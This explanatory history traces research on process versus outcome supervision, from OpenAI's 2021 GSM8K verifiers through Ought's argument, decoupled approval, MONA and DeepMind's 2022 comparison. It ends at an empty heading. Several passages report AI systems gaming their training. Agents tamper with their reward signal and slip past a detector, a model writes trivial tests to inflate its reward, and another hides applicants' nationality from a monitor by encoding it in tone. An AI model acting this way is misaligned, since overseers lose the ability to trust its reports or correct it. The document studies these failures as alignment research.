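# Origins of PRM800K: process and outcome supervision before "Let's Verify Step by Step"

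## Background and OpenAI's 2021 verifiers: judging solutions by their final answers

PRM800K is a dataset of 800,000 human judgements, each on a single step of a language model's solution to a mathematical problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) released it with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, after using it to train a model that picks correct solutions from many attempts.

The question behind PRM800K is whether a model should learn from feedback on its final answers or on its individual steps. A program can easily check a numerical answer against an answer key, but a person usually has to read the steps. However, checking only the answer can miss bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

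### One problem, two ways to mark it

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, shows the difference. Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat? The human-written solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each. A language model can write out similar steps before it answers, and these are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

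Outcome supervision is training feedback based only on the final result, in this case whether the answer is 6. Process supervision is training feedback on each step of the reasoning. Suppose a model produces two faulty solutions to Beth's problem. The first is a single line, 4 + 2 = 6. The second starts well but treats a dozen as ten and ends at 5.

| Solution | Step | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
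|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + 2 = 6 | right | wrong |
| Second | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | wrong | right |
| Second | 8 × 10 = 80 cookies | wrong | wrong |
| Second | 80 / 16 = 5 each | wrong | wrong |

The first solution is a false positive: it earns a mark of "correct" because its answer is right, although adding batches to dozens makes no sense. The second is close to a good solution, yet outcome supervision condemns all three of its lines alike, including the one that matches the human solution exactly. Process supervision shows where the slip occurred. (The last line divides correctly. It counts as wrong because it builds on the 80.)

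The work that led to PRM800K mostly used this feedback to train a second model. The first model, the generator, writes candidate solutions, and the second, a reward model (called a verifier in the 2021 work), learns to score them. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from whether the final answer was right, while a process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from whether the steps are right. OpenAI's 2021 verifiers were ORMs.

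### GSM8K and the trouble with fine-tuning

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K to find out why language models that matched people on many other tasks kept failing at multi-step arithmetic. It holds about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes 2 to 8 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. The set is hard for models because its problems are varied. The problem writers were told not to reuse a setting or a template, and the team measured the similarity between problems to enforce this.

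Freelance contractors wrote the problems and their solutions, and other workers then solved each problem again. The team fixed or discarded any problem where the two answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7 percent of problems, and the team used that figure as its estimate of how many were broken. The estimate was probably too low, because Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked a sample of the test problems in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found errors in at least 5 percent.

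The contractors explained their solutions in ordinary sentences, whereas several earlier datasets gave only equations or final answers. Cobbe and colleagues hoped that this would give insight into the "internal monologues" of language models. It also made GSM8K usable for research on individual solution steps, and DeepMind used both the dataset and the verifier method for such research a year later.

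The team used the obvious method, fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They trained models from the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's large language models of the time, to reproduce the human solutions word by word. The models often got simple arithmetic wrong, so the team gave them a calculator that filled in the result whenever a model wrote an expression in a set format. At test time, each model wrote one solution per problem and was graded only on its final answer.

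The results were poor. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), did much better than the smaller ones, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, the team estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many, to solve 80 percent of the test problems. They called this extrapolation naive, and models have since gone well past 80 percent. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus. In 2021, though, the estimate was a good reason to look for something other than a bigger model.

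When the team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer without written steps, its score fell from 20.6 percent to 5.2 percent. The written steps helped the model reach correct answers, but they also made it fragile. The model wrote one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and, in Cobbe and colleagues' view, could not go back and correct an error, so a solution that went wrong usually did not recover.

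### The verifier recipe

Their remedy was to let the model try many times and to train a second model to choose among the attempts.

The team first fine-tuned the generator for only two epochs, or passes through the training problems. More training would have improved its accuracy with a single guess per problem. But with 100 guesses, the chance that at least one was right peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, because the model grew overconfident and its guesses became more alike. A verifier can only pick a correct solution if the generator has produced one, so the team stopped early to keep the guesses varied.

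Next, the generator produced 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. This gave about 750,000 labelled solutions, and no human had to read them.

The team then trained the verifier on this collection for one epoch. The verifier started as a copy of the generator, with a small addition that let it output a score after every token, meant as the probability that the solution is correct. Let *z* be the label of a solution, 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v* be the score after a given token. The training loss at that token is the squared error (*v* − *z*)². The team added the ordinary language-modelling loss on the human solutions, with equal weight, so that the verifier kept learning to predict the text of solutions while it learned to score them. Leaving out the language-modelling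 loss made the verifier worse.

Every token in a solution carries the same label, but the score after a token can depend only on the text up to that point. The score that minimises the expected squared error is therefore the share of solutions with that same beginning that reach the right answer. For example, the faulty solution that ends at 5 pulls the score for the line "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" toward 0, while attempts that open with the same line and continue to 96 and 6 pull it toward 1. If most attempts go that way, the score ends up high. A verifier can thus learn something about single steps from labels based only on the final answer. However, it learns how often a step leads to the right number, rather than whether the step is sound. A solution that consists of "4 + 2 = 6" is always labelled correct because it has the right number, so training on these labels would not lower its score.

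At test time the generator writes 100 solutions to a new problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Using a reward model, such as this verifier, to pick the best of N samples is called best-of-N. Majority voting uses no reward model and takes the most common final answer, on the reasoning that mistakes tend to scatter over different numbers. Lightman and colleagues later used it as a baseline that any reward model ought to beat. Cobbe and colleagues improved their verifier's results slightly by letting only the top-ranked solutions vote. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples.

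### What the verifiers achieved

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The team estimated that the gain was roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. The comparison somewhat overstates the verifier's advantage, since generating a hundred solutions with the small model takes more computation than generating one with the large model, even before the verifier scores them. This extra computation is needed for every question.

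In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent on a test drawn from the dataset. The new system scored 55 percent on the same problems, nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3.

The verifier outperformed plain fine-tuning only when the training set had enough problems. The team's explanation was that, with too few, it memorised the answers. A verifier that has seen 100 solutions to each of a few problems can lower its loss by remembering that the answer to the cookie problem is 6, without learning anything about reasoning that would carry over to new problems. The largest verifiers overtook fine-tuning with fewer training problems, though they still needed a fair number.

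Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that gives a single score at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but then began to overfit, while the verifier that scored every token kept improving and performed better in the end. The team hypothesised that scoring every token, the harder task, encourages the model to evaluate the reasoning throughout a solution rather than rely on memorised answers. Scoring every token is still outcome supervision, because every token in a solution gets the same label, based on the final answer.

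Another of their experiments weakens that hypothesis. Dropout is a standard guard against overfitting that switches off a random part of the network, in this case 20 percent, at each training step. When the team added dropout to the verifier with a single score, it performed about as well as the verifier that scored every token. Since dropout has nothing to do with reasoning, much of the advantage of token-level scoring may have come from reduced overfitting rather than better evaluation of the reasoning steps.

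### Weaknesses in the answer key

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and enter the training data as correct, but they did not count them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that DeepMind trained on final answers alone. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

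The 2021 experiments also scored test solutions only by their final answers, so the results could not reveal the false positives in the training labels. A verifier that preferred the face-mask solution to a clean one would have scored just as well. The 55 percent is therefore the share of problems with a correct final answer, and some of those answers may have come from faulty reasoning.

Such a verifier can still penalize faulty reasoning. The appendix shows five solutions with the verifier's score for each token. One solution has the right final answer but a faulty explanation, and the verifier gives it a low score. The low score was a mistake according to the labels, but the team noted that it was deserved. The team picked the five examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

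A second weakness appeared when the team had the generator write more solutions. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 per problem, then fell. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, but a score can be high because the solution is good or because the verifier made an error. Generating more solutions keeps the good ones but makes it more likely that the verifier will rate a wrong solution above all the right ones. The team described these as "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", although the generator was sampling at random and had not been trained to exploit the verifier.

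How early this limit sets in depends on how the verifier is trained. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier in the 2021 style from a 7-billion-parameter model, updating only a small set of added weights. On GSM8K, it got no further benefit from more than 4 candidates. A different training loss, which compares right and wrong solutions in pairs, produced a clearly better verifier from the same data. Both verifiers learned from final answers alone, so at least part of the first one's weakness came from its training method rather than from outcome labels. With very large numbers of candidates, however, the better verifier's lead over majority voting began to shrink, which Hosseini and colleagues compared to the decline in the 2021 results.

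The last warning sign came from varying the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and even a verifier far smaller than its generator was still useful. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish solutions, and may do little thorough checking. They based this on scores and did not look inside the models, but another of the five examples in the appendix fits it. A solution subtracts 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one. The arithmetic is tidy but the answer is wrong, and the verifier scored the solution as correct. To catch that mistake, a verifier has to keep track of which number belongs to which object, and a label on the final answer doesn't show which line mixed them up.

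## Ought's April 2022 case for supervising process, not outcomes

Some of the 2021 verifiers' faults came from the answer key used to label their training data. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a much broader case against training AI on results in a blog post for Ought, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation that was building Elicit, an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature. The post is about which kinds of AI system people could still trust once those systems make most important decisions.

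### The argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun placed AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. At the outcome-based end, developers train a whole system at once (end-to-end training) to improve one final score, and the parts take whatever form raises that score. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But that component is trained only to help choose winning moves, so it need not represent anything a person would recognise. At the process-based end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. They can then trust the system because they have reasons to think the steps are right. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although nobody had watched a similar telescope succeed.

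One of their examples is an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns, so training reinforces whatever advice turned out to make money. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each proposal thoroughly. An adviser between the two could imitate human choices made beforehand but use predicted long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to end up somewhere in the middle.

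Ought's short-term reason for preferring process was that many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast about a vaccine was right, and much of government policy and theoretical research has the same problem. By contrast, companies can easily measure what keeps people watching videos or what persuades them in a short conversation, so outcome-based training would make AI good at persuasion long before it made AI good at planning. People can still supervise a long task if they can divide it into short ones they can judge. Answers to school maths problems are easy to check, so this reason gives little direct support to labelling the steps of a solution.

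The long-term reason was safety. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train on a stand-in such as profit or user ratings. A weak system can raise that measure mainly by doing its job, but a much more capable one might find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions that produce the measure, and training would reinforce that too. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that process supervision offers "safety by construction" because there is no outcome measure to game and each part of the system has a role that people understand.

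That phrase overstates the benefit, because a supervisor's opinion of a step is also a score, and training can reinforce steps that only look good. Under process supervision, the system can still raise its score by misleading the supervisor about a proposal, but no longer by interfering with the world to produce a good result.

The last part of the argument was about lock-in. Training all the parts of a modular system together can nearly always improve a chosen metric, but the parts then no longer do separately understandable jobs, and it is hard to go back. Computer vision and language processing had both taken this route. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagined that one part of an advanced process-based system might evaluate every proposed change and reject any that blurred the roles of the others, but they conceded that the pull toward such a system was much weaker than the pull toward joint training.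 In 2022 they thought either approach could still prevail, and they wanted researchers to develop process-based methods early so that a workable alternative would exist if outcome-based systems caused trouble. They noted that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on process. Both companies published experiments with feedback on steps within about a year.

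### Separate parts and labelled steps

Ought had in mind systems built from parts that people can understand one at a time. For PRM800K, OpenAI later labelled the steps that a single network wrote, which is a weaker form of process supervision.

The cookie problem shows why. In a system of parts, one call to a model might work out the number of cookies and pass only "96 cookies, 16 people" to a second call, which divides. The second call receives nothing else, so the 96 must have contributed to the answer. A single network that writes the whole solution can use the original question at every step, so it might compute the 6 internally without using the line it wrote about 96 cookies. In *Iterated Decomposition*, a later paper from Ought, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) drew the same distinction, writing that developers cannot verify that a chain of thought was causally necessary for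 the answer that follows it. A human label can certify that a line is correct without establishing that it led to the answer.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also wanted to limit how much hidden computation happens inside each part. They acknowledged that any neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training sets its weights according to how well the whole network performs.

### Amplification and book summaries

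Ought claimed almost no new ideas in the post and gave most of the credit for any it contained to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, which he described in 2018 with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. In this method, a person facing a question that is too hard splits it into easier ones, has copies of a model answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself. The improved model can help with harder questions in the next round, and no one ever needs to observe how an answer worked out in the world.

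OpenAI applied a similar idea to books in 2021. Jeff Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Reppert and colleagues noted in their review of this work that the structure makes human feedback possible. A rater can compare the summary of a section with the section itself, which takes far less time than reading the book.

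### Decoupled approval and the tampering argument

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Tampering means raising one's score by corrupting or influencing the feedback instead of doing the task. They focused on reinforcement learning, where an AI agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Their example was a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings and could raise them by gradually making the user easier to please.

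A simpler case shows the mechanism. Suppose an agent can do its work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action that the agent has just taken. Working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so training makes pressing more likely. Decoupled approval changes this in three steps:

1. A supervisor scores actions by how good they seem overall, including their later consequences. Training then needs to maximise only the score for the present action.
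2. The agent picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and submits the other to the supervisor as a query.
3. The supervisor scores the query, and training changes the probability of the queried action.

If the agent presses the button 30 percent of the time, pressing adds 3 points to the average score, whatever the query is about. A query about working receives 1 + 3 = 4 on average, and a query about pressing receives 0 + 3 = 3. The button still inflates the scores, but by the same amount, so working keeps its correct one-point lead.

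The proof generalises this. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the supervisor's true approval of the queried action *k* in situation *s*, let *c* be the amount that tampering adds, and let π(*k*|*s*) be the probability that the agent picks *k*. Each update to the agent is proportional to (δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*), where ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. Because the agent chose the query independently of the action it took, the average effect of *c* is the product of the averages of *c* and ∇log π(*k*|*s*). The average of ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is always zero, so tampering has no effect on the expected update.

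Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in each pair encodes the score, so an agent can change its score by pushing them. The table gives some of their results.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average apple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
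| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the penalty eventually learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Approval prevented most of the tampering even without decoupling. Agents trained with approval alone tampered when blocks lay in their path but did not seek them out, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A second version of the method, built on a different learning algorithm, was less effective, and its agents still tampered in 12 percent of episodes.

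The proof assumes that tampering inflates every query equally, which the team considered too strong for many real settings. An action that raises the score only for queries about itself would violate this assumption. The supervisor in the experiment was also artificial, a network that had learned from the true rewards. The results therefore support the claim about incentives but don't show that people are good at judging actions in advance, and Ought's case depends on both.

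### Objections, and a test in Elicit

A commenter, Ivan Vendrov, raised two objections to the post, one of them about lock-in. Vendrov saw no reason why the people maintaining a process-based system would make it protect the separate roles of its parts, since they would face strong pressure to optimise end to end for the result. Vendrov thought cost was a more likely defence against that pressure. A robot arm that combines a general vision network with a general action network could be cheaper than a custom-made one, because many products can share the cost of training the two networks. Another commenter replied that maintainers would also worry about a system that works in training but fails in unfamiliar conditions, which is a risk of optimising for the result alone.

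The other objection was that complex modular systems may be no easier to make safe. Vendrov thought he could probably predict a machine-learning system's failures more easily than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code, if he knew what result the system had learned to produce and in what environment. Scarce human supervision might then be more useful for specifying the outcome better. Nobody replied to this objection. It is strongest where a good measure of the outcome exists, as in mathematics, and weaker for the long-range forecasts and policy decisions that Ought cared most about.

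Ought's own test, in January 2023, bears on whether modular systems can compete. Reppert and colleagues used language models to answer questions about research papers in Elicit. A developer began with a simple division of the task, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it. The developer ran this on papers with known answers, inspected the record of every call to the model to find the part that had failed, repaired that part, and repeated the cycle. These are the results on test examples that the developers had held back:

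| Question | Simple division | Final version | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The gains are large, though some of the test sets are small. A plain keyword search reached 94 percent on the first question. The developers designed one branch of the system to copy how a human reader reasons, by identifying the groups in a trial and judging whether any looks like a placebo group. That branch added almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from checking every paragraph.

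The bigger limitation is that the developers always had the correct answers and used them to find and fix failures. In effect, they optimised for outcomes by hand while keeping the system's parts readable. This shows that people can inspect and repair such a system, but it does not test supervision where outcomes are unknown. Reppert and colleagues largely agreed with Vendrov's first point. They expected that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "crush" process supervision on performance.

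### What carries the safety case

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed process supervision in an August 2022 post on how to align powerful AI if it arrived very soon. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Steven Byrnes worked out which parts of Karnofsky's version provide the safety in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023).

Readable steps were not among them. Each step that an AI prints is itself the outcome of hidden computation, Byrnes pointed out, so a sensible-looking plan says little about the thinking behind it. Karnofsky's version would even allow an AI to brainstorm for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then propose to send an email. The protection comes from cutting the AI off from the internet and from people during those hours, and from having supervisors judge a sample of its proposals before anyone carries them out. The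 resulting training signal affects only the thinking since the previous step. Training thus never rewards an action for what it brought about in the world, and a small, unnoticed grab for money or influence cannot earn a better score and grow through repetition. (Byrnes read Ought's version as resting on something else, the limit on hidden computation.)

Byrnes accepted that this solves the problem of accidentally rewarding such behaviour. But an AI might still form long-term goals during training and act on them later. Byrnes considered this a massive problem, while Karnofsky considered it a less likely one. The method also trains an AI to make its proposals look better than they are. Both thought this was unlikely to lead to catastrophe by itself.

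The drawback of supervising process is an alignment tax, the performance lost by using a safer method. Byrnes expected the tax to be very high for powerful AI, perhaps so high that the AI could achieve nothing significant. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but a supervisor who has not followed the design cannot tell it from a thousand similar proposals that lead nowhere. Training rewards only what the supervisor can recognise as good, so it gives the AI no incentive to find the useful question. Byrnes assumed that future AI would learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and warned that the conclusion might not apply to language models. He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023.

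### MONA

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much the same idea experimentally under a new name, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to, and training maximises that action's score alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the scores over the whole task, so an early action also gets credit for any later reward it makes possible. In the main experiments, both methods received the same feedback on each step and differed only in how they assigned credit.

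In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct and another for the share of tests its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

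In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewritten texts passed the monitor, but the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. In one run of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty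 and the model still hid the information, which suggests that the monitor mattered less than one might expect.

These results count against relying on step labels alone. The ordinary agents had feedback on every step, as in OpenAI's and DeepMind's work on mathematics, and still learned to cheat across steps. Where the feedback comes from matters too. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten text by letting a fixed model make the decision and checking the result. The cheating came back, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. This counts against several automatic labelling methods that derive each step's label from the results that follow it.

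All three test environments were artificial, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just prints the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, and they accepted a drawback like the one Byrnes described. The program AlphaGo once made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it.

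Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. But the agent loses the incentive to use one step to set up undeserved rewards for later ones.

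## DeepMind's November 2022 comparison of process- and outcome-based feedback

Ought's April 2022 post presented arguments but no experiments. Seven months later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on GSM8K with process-based and outcome-based feedback and measured their errors. They credited the framing to Ought's post and to informal discussion, and believed theirs was the first experimental paper to discuss it.

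The closest earlier comparison was OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The model first learned to imitate recorded human browsing, command by command, which is a form of process supervision. A reward model trained on people's preferences between finished answers then supplied outcome feedback. People preferred the reward model's pick from 64 answers to the answer of the imitation-only model 68 percent of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58 percent of the time. But every version of WebGPT started from imitation, and none used a reward model trained on steps, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback.

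### Two error rates

The DeepMind team reported two error rates for most of its models. Final-answer error is the share of test problems for which the final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step, so it measures the false positives that OpenAI did not count in 2021. The team reported the two separately because a program can easily filter out wrong answers but not false positives. A student may be worse off with a nonsensical explanation than with none.

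Measuring trace error takes human readers. For each model, raters read solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly.

### Imitation and final-answer training

All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the most process-based approach, the team fine-tuned it to reproduce GSM8K's human-written solutions, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Uesato and colleagues counted this imitation as process supervision because the model learns each step from a person. For the most outcome-based approach, the model was given no human reasoning except five worked examples in its prompt, and it learned only from whether its final answers were right.

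For this final-answer training, the team used a method from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a solution to each training problem, and a program discards those with wrong answers. Developers fine-tune the original model on the remaining solutions, have the new model try the problems again, and repeat until the gains stop. In the original version, when the model got a problem wrong, it tried again with the right answer as a hint. It then trained on the reasoning that led to that answer, with the hint removed. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 10.7 percent of GSM8K's test problems, compared with 5.8 percent when fine-tuned on answers without steps. Training without the hints lowered the score only slightly, to 10.1 percent.

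The filter cannot stop false positives. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more solutions, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and the written working on addition problems became meaningless, so they kept the randomness low. DeepMind drew 96 solutions per problem and, in the version without imitation, trained on every one with a right answer. Some of the trace error that DeepMind found may come from this choice rather than from outcome supervision itself.

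### Two reward models and the human labels

The team also trained an ORM and a PRM. Both read a solution and predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and they differ only in their training labels. For the ORM, the label after every step records whether the final answer is correct, as in OpenAI's 2021 method. A program could assign these labels to about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 training problems. For the PRM, the label after each step records whether all the steps so far are correct, which the team knew no reliable way to compute.

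DeepMind hired people to label the solution steps. Raters saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. DeepMind then treated every step before the mistake as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. The team had first asked raters to write a corrected step as well, but dropped this because it could not explain the task precisely enough.

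To qualify, raters had to locate the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the authors agreed, and only 21 of 91 candidates passed. The team later discarded the work of four of these raters, about a fifth of the data, because they disagreed too often with the others. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of its budget, the team collected labels only on problems where the imitation model's majority vote was wrong.

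The ORM thus had more than 400 times as many labelled solutions as the PRM. Because the PRM's set was so small, the team started from the trained ORM and adjusted it gently instead of training the PRM from scratch.

### Expert iteration

STaR is a simple case of expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed this method for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slower search program, the expert, uses these suggestions to explore many lines of play and find better moves. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

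At DeepMind the language model was the apprentice, and generating many candidates and selecting among them took the place of the search. The team tried three ways of selecting:

- Final-answer training draws 96 full solutions and keeps those with the right answer (only one per problem if the model began with imitation).
- The ORM version draws 96 full solutions and keeps the one with the highest ORM score.
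- The PRM version draws 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score and continues from there, for at most 15 steps.

The model then trained on the selected solutions, for up to five rounds.

### Choosing one answer from 96

At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions. When there was a reward model, the team used reward-weighted voting, which combines best-of-N and majority voting. This method adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions with the same final answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and returns the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

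Suppose a model writes six solutions to the cookie problem, where the right answer is 6:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 1.3 |

Majority voting returns 8. Best-of-N returns 5 because the reward model gave a bad solution the highest score. Reward-weighted voting returns 6. In DeepMind's tests, reward-weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with best-of-N. It works only if a program can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers but hard for essays.

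*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With the strongest generator it tested, majority voting solved 80.0 percent of GSM8K problems, a verifier alone solved 65.9 percent, and the two combined solved 82.3 percent.

Li and colleagues also labelled steps without human raters. For a solution with a wrong answer, their algorithm checks whether each intermediate result also occurs in some solution with a right answer. It marks the first result that doesn't, and everything after it, as wrong. In the faulty cookie solution that ends at 5, it would accept the 8 dozen and reject the 80 cookies, as a human would. But the algorithm only looks for mistakes in solutions with wrong answers, so it would miss "4 + 2 = 6". These labels slightly improved the scores of two weaker generators but reduced the strongest one's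 from 82.3 to 81.5 percent. When DeepMind tried the same heuristic, final-answer error was 15.9 percent, somewhat worse than with either the ORM or the PRM.

### Results

The table gives the main results. Two raters often disagreed about a solution, so the brackets show the trace error when both raters must find a mistake and when only one must.

| Training of the generator | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
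|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final-answer training | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Expert iteration with ORM, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then expert iteration with ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
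| Imitation, then expert iteration with PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

(The paper's conclusion gives 3.4 and 12.7 percent for the trace errors that its results table lists as 3.5 and 12.4.)

Imitation and final-answer training reached nearly the same final-answer error, but imitation used hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while final-answer training used at most four. Outcome supervision was therefore much more efficient for anyone who needed only the answer.

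Final-answer training did worse on reasoning. Nearly a fifth of its correct answers had a wrong step behind them, compared with about a ninth for imitation. The face-mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", is one example. The team picked it because it was bad, but a random sample of the model's flawed solutions includes one just as odd. The problem describes a class with 30 boys, but the solution gives the number as 3. It repeats many times that there are three times as many girls as boys, then adds 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 other children to get the correct total of 123.

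Adding a reward model improved both measures, and the kind of label it was trained on made little difference. When added to a model trained by imitation, the PRM did slightly better than the ORM. The best system used an ORM, so it learned from human solutions but not from human labels on steps.

The model in the sixth row matters most for the argument about supervision. It had no human reasoning to learn from except the five examples in its prompt, and its reward model learned only from final answers. Even so, its trace error was 5.5 percent, less than half that of the final-answer model with the same kind of reranking. Selecting training solutions by ORM score worked better than selecting them by the answer key, even though the ORM only approximates the answer key. A plausible reason is that the answer key accepts every solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, while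 the ORM can give such a solution a low score.

Reward models also let a system decline to answer when its best answer scores low. For the imitation-trained model with a PRM, skipping the 30 percent of problems with the lowest scores cut final-answer error about fivefold, from 14.1 percent to 2.7 percent on the problems it answered. For the final-answer model with an ORM, the reduction was about threefold.

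### Why the ORM learned to judge steps

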